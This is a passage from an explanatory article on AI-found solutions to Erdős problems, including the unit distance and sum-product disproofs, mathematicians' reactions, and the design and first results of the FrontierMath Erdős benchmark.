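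The other contributors to the companion paper strongly support this explanation. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove it. Will Sawin showed why the third condition is so demanding. Replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields, at Alexeev's suggestion, but kept their degree bounded and found none. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so.

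Tsimerman also warned that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. The warning applies to some extent to Bloom's description of the construction as natural, although Bloom said it was natural only in hindsight.

Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result had taught mathematicians anything about the problem. In his view, it showed that number theory is far more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it provided no new geometric tools, which a proof would probably have needed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed with much of this, telling Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician."

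Bloom thought the human contribution should not be overlooked. Researchers at OpenAI and the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper had significantly improved the proof. Sawin, for instance, noticed that one splitting prime was enough where the model had used many. Scientific American reported that the result would not have been so convincing without humans to "clean up" the AI's work. Bloom's claim was narrower. He wrote that the original proof was "completely valid" and that people were still vital for digesting it, improving it and exploring its consequences.

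### Gowers and Alon

Gowers also cared whether the model had found a proof or a counterexample. When Bubeck told him about the result on a call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was greatly relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample.

He tried to justify the relief by asking how long a list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. He thought the list for this proof would be fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample". He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the related Erdős distinct distances problem would need a much longer one.

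Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, "without any hesitation". He drew a stronger conclusion about the future than Bloom did. He bet that progress would not level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than expected. Even if progress did stall, he thought humans would probably find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems.

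Noga Alon of Princeton University did not rate the result lower for being a counterexample. He wrote that the AI had done what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do, and that it was hard to overestimate the potential impact on mathematics. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems himself, later told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was "no point anymore".

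Later events favour Gowers's bet. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them and describes most as general proofs. Bloom's reason for being less impressed by the unit distance result was sound, but it would not apply to most of these results.

### The sum-product conjecture

Bloom predicted in the companion paper that number theorists would soon look at other open problems in discrete geometry. He soon used number fields on a related problem in his own area. *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture.

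Adding every pair of numbers from 1 to 100, including each number with itself, gives only 199 different sums, but multiplying every pair gives 2,906 different products. The first hundred powers of 2 give 5,050 sums but only 199 products. The conjecture is that for a large set of N numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to N². Bloom and his three co-authors constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most N^(2 − c), for a fixed c > 0. They sketch an argument that c can be at least 0.00000087.

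Their construction also uses number fields of growing degree and relies on units, which are whole numbers of the field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers in the field. The set consists of all products of a unit from one bounded window and a whole number from another. Multiplying two units gives a unit in a slightly larger window, so the unit parts produce few new products. The number of sums stays limited because everything lies in a box that isn't much bigger than the set requires. Both effects and the size of the set are exponential in the degree, which again gives a fixed power.

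The only units among the integers are 1 and −1, so the construction does not work for them. The conjecture remains open for integers, which were Erdős's main interest. Most existing arguments use no number theory and work equally well for any set of real numbers. The result shows that no argument of that kind can prove the full conjecture for the integers.

Bloom and colleagues produced all the main ideas and wrote the paper themselves. They say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try, and that they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on. It suggested one short lemma, which replaced a more complicated published result. Their work is good evidence for the "yes" in Bloom's "moderated yes", because a method that an AI had used on one problem helped people solve another.

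### Bloom's reservations

Nine days after the unit distance announcement, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quoted Bloom as saying that AI does much better at some kinds of mathematics than others. As far as he knew, it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a very abstract field that connects distant parts of mathematics. In the companion paper, Litt had made a similar observation about his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, but did not expect it to stay true for long.

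Bloom's remark went out of date as a general description within months. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI's October release covers most broad areas of mathematics. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that it includes a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, found that the release settled almost all the field's major open problems. Bloom's remark may still hold for category theory itself. AI's success was also still uneven within his own catalogue in September, when the best model solved 3% of the hard problems he chose for *FrontierMath Erdős*.

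Bloom's other reservation has held up better. He told Quanta Magazine in August that people without much mathematical background were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages, having asked an AI to find a proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. Price says he can't verify his solutions either, but he and Barreto find mathematicians who can.

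Readers had good reason to distrust papers of that length. In May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that his company's models could not produce hundred-page proofs, though the company was working towards them. Checking the proofs in Lean could in principle remove the doubt, and 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. But four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

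Bloom asked whether the unit distance proof taught anyone something new. Even a perfect Lean check would not answer that, so somebody has to read the paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton listed at least 13 problems from the October release that he cared about a lot. He thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly and expected that checking and digesting them all would take months.

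## Whether solved Erdős problems measure AI progress

Quoting the number of Erdős problems that AI has solved is much easier than judging a single proof as Bloom does, which takes time and expertise. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calls the problems "something of a central benchmark" for AI in mathematics, though an informal one. Bloom had criticised this use of his site, and in 2026 he worked with Epoch AI on a stricter test built from the same list.

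### The case for using the list

Most mathematics benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, which can leak into a model's training data. An unsolved problem has no solution to memorise, so a model that solves one has done some research. This argument depends on the problem really being unsolved, as the October 2025 dispute showed.

Bloom's public list held 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026. The easiest are at the level of a school competition and the hardest are central to whole fields, so the list could in principle be used to measure progress by both weak and strong models. Many of the statements are short enough to write in Lean without much preparation, which lets a computer check the answers.

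AI companies had already adopted Erdős problems as a measure of progress. Google DeepMind ran an agent on all 700 problems then listed as open. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company found its unit distance disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. According to Quanta Magazine, the ten results that OpenAI announced in August included solutions to three more Erdős problems.

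### The database, the wiki and Formal Conjectures

Bloom and Terence Tao maintain a public GitHub database that records each problem's status and whether anyone has written its statement or solution in Lean. Bloom's site shows some of this information on the problem pages. For example, a December 2025 copy of Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143* notes that a formal statement exists. The page also lets users mark the problem as difficult or tractable, which could have helped people compare results, but nobody had done so.

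Tao's wiki page lists caveats and sorts AI contributions by kind. The sorting matters because many contributions are not new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied the page's data up to 30 June 2026 and gave two slightly different counts for each category. There were 184 or 185 cases of formalisation and 77 or 84 of literature search, both more than the number of cases of AI working alone. The wiki records only what people reported, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

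Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a free library of open problems stated in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents it as an evolving benchmark. The library also has frozen subsets so researchers can test different systems on identical statements.

### A "purely human benchmark"

In December 2025, Deleted User 968128 (2025) suggested on the Lean community's forum, in *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, that Bloom add an AI agent to his site. The agent would collect papers and comments, credit contributors and look for ideas to reuse on related problems.

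Bloom declined, at least for the foreseeable future. He wanted to keep the site simple, as a "purely human benchmark". He said he did not use AI to collect or transcribe problems, and certainly not to invent new ones in Erdős's style. Because AI now generates or alters so much online content, he hoped to "keep one small corner human". He suspected this would also help AI systems trained on the site, which might otherwise learn too much from their own output.

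The policy covers the site's content and features. ChatGPT had written much of the code, and Bloom was happy for users to find solutions with any AI tools they liked. He also accepted that someone else might build an AI-based site around his list, but said he would not do so himself.

This also helps make AI tests fairer, though Bloom did not present it that way. If a model had chosen or reworded the problems, a high score might partly reflect which problems models can state easily.

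### Bloom's case against counting

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, which he wrote with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, Bloom explains why he had objected to using the whole site as a benchmark. The problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had already spent on them. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

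A simple count of solved Erdős problems gives Problem 397 the same weight as the unit distance problem, which specialists had studied for 80 years. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of Problem 397 in January 2026, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the problem had appeared in a 2012 contest to select China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

Bloom singles out AI's solutions to three famous problems, calling them "a watershed moment" in its ability to do meaningful mathematical research. The three are the unit distance problem, which is number 90 on his site, and Problems 146 and 183. Each had been the subject of numerous papers. Problem 146 is about how many edges a network can have if it avoids certain smaller networks. Problem 183 is to find how many points are needed to force a triangle of a single colour when every link between two points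 is given one of k colours.

The site's totals can hide such progress. Willems charts the GitHub database in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. On 17 October 2026, the database held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not. The resolved share had risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since September 2025, but the number of unresolved problems had also risen, by five, because the list had grown by 229.

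The size of the drop also depends on the starting date. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* counted 685 open problems on 31 October 2025. From that date, the number fell by 40, if the two counts define "open" the same way.

Solved Erdős problems may not measure AI progress, because the database has several labels for problems without a full answer, such as "falsifiable" for an open problem that a finite counterexample could settle. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, noted that the site's colour scheme treats some of these labels as open and others as solved. In the October figures, 593 problems are open in the strictest sense, 625 are open according to the colours, and 645 are open if every unresolved label counts.

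The totals also do not show what AI contributed. Willems counts 177 problems that changed to "resolved" between September 2025 and October 2026, but we cannot tell from the dates who or what solved them, and some changed only because someone found an old paper. The database is also slow to update. It recorded only one such change in the 38 days before 17 October, although OpenAI released 372 results during that period.

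### Nine statements out of 353

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its proof-searching agent, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures. This sounds like nine solved problems, but the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others. The nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those as unambiguously resolved:

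| Problem | What the agent settled |
| --- | --- |
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself |
| 26 | A weaker variant, whose disproof also disproves the original |
| 741 | Two readings of "density" in one part, with a third reading still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed, with the main problem still open |

Reporting the result as four out of 353 would be just as misleading, since the 353 are also statements, not problems. The DeepMind team had a clear denominator, which most announcements lack, but it included only what volunteers and staff had happened to formalise.

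Other researchers have since used five of these cases to compare the cost and success rate of three theorem-proving systems (*h1*, 2026). The five are two parts of Problem 12 and Problems 138, 152 and 26. Giving each system the same tasks is a reasonable way to compare them, but three of the five tasks belong to problems that remained open in September, so solving all five would not mean solving five Erdős problems.

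### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Adamczewski and Bloom published their benchmark on 1 September 2026. Bloom chose the problems he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open on his site. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

The selection includes the sum-product conjecture for integers, which remained open after Bloom and his co-authors found a counterexample for real numbers. It also includes the $5,000 question about arithmetic progressions; Bloom and Sisask had proved its first case. When a problem had several versions, Bloom usually chose the hardest. For Problem 138, he chose the main version, which DeepMind's agent had not settled.

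The benchmark's 68 conjectures cover only 65 numbered problems. One problem has two parts. Another asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, barring complications in the foundations of mathematics, so each value became a separate conjecture. A complete solution to this problem could therefore add three to a model's score.

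Fifty of the formal statements came from Formal Conjectures. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Some other benchmarks of open problems require an object that a computer can test, such as a particular graph. This requirement excludes most research questions and makes a task impossible if no such object exists.

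Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement, without redefining its terms or assuming the result.

### The first results

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

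Astra solved a third problem during the same run. OpenAI had not published the model's prices, so Epoch AI measured its spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the cost of the third solution to $405 and excluded it. The correction is imperfect because Astra had planned its work around an incorrect budget display.

They also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. These do not count towards its score, but they brought the number of solved problems to five:

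| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The benchmark run alone cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem. The extra attempts solved more problems, but most of the extra money went on failures. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none.

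Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest on the site. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of 2 work, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős believed that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

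Problem 126 concerns how many primes must divide at least one of the sums you get by adding every pair from n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved a lower bound of order log n, and Erdős later asked for any bound that grows faster. Astra raised the bound to order √n. In four attempts, it found what seem to be three distinct proofs, two of which give weaker bounds.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points.

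Astra's proof is surprisingly short. It lines up the n points of a graph in every possible order and, for each order, counts the points joined to the first one. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the graph does not contain a given tree on k points, they total at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both expressions by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain the tree.

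Bloom thinks the proof of Problem 571 is the hardest of the five and that mathematicians will need some time to understand it properly. He wrote informal explanations of all five for his site, as placeholders until experts write full papers.

### How well the design holds up

Bloom calls his selection "very personal and subjective". It leans towards his own interests, with seven problems on Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all sums of two members are different), and one new idea might conceivably settle several of them. Still, a knowledgeable person's choice is clearly better than treating all the problems as equal. Like any selector, Bloom could judge how hard people had found a problem but not how hard its solution would turn out to be, as the short proof of Problem 548 shows.

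Requiring a Lean proof is a more serious weakness. OpenAI's original proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, but a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof cites. A model that found the same argument during the benchmark would very probably run out of money before finishing the Lean version, so it would score nothing for a result Bloom considers a watershed. Astra's two scoring solutions both use elementary methods. The 3% is best read as a minimum for what the model could do with $300 per problem.

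Another test, First Proof, avoided this drawback by accepting proofs in ordinary language. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, judging novelty and exposition as well as correctness, and at least one AI system passed on seven of the ten problems. But the organisers must find referees again for every new system. Contributors had also already solved the problems, without publishing the answers, so the results do not show how AI does on open problems.

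Training data will become a problem for *FrontierMath Erdős* as people publish solutions. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone at any cost. Many came from OpenAI's October release. None of the models tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so they could not have learnt those solutions from their training data.

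For later models, Epoch AI can remove the problems solved before their cutoff and compare every model on the rest. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the problems that AI has found easiest. Astra's score would fall to zero because both of its solutions would be removed. Before any filtering, the test excludes only complete published solutions, so a model may still combine ideas from existing papers. Experts can need a long time to decide how much of a proof is new.

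Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark partly in response to a lecture Tao gave at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. The benchmark addresses these complaints well for Epoch AI's own runs. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems in advance, let the models work without human guidance, and reported the failures and costs, including those of expensive extra attempts that mostly failed.

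The benchmark cannot make AI companies report their own experiments in the same way. OpenAI disclosed more in October than it had for the unit distance result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, and very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model had on the other 362.
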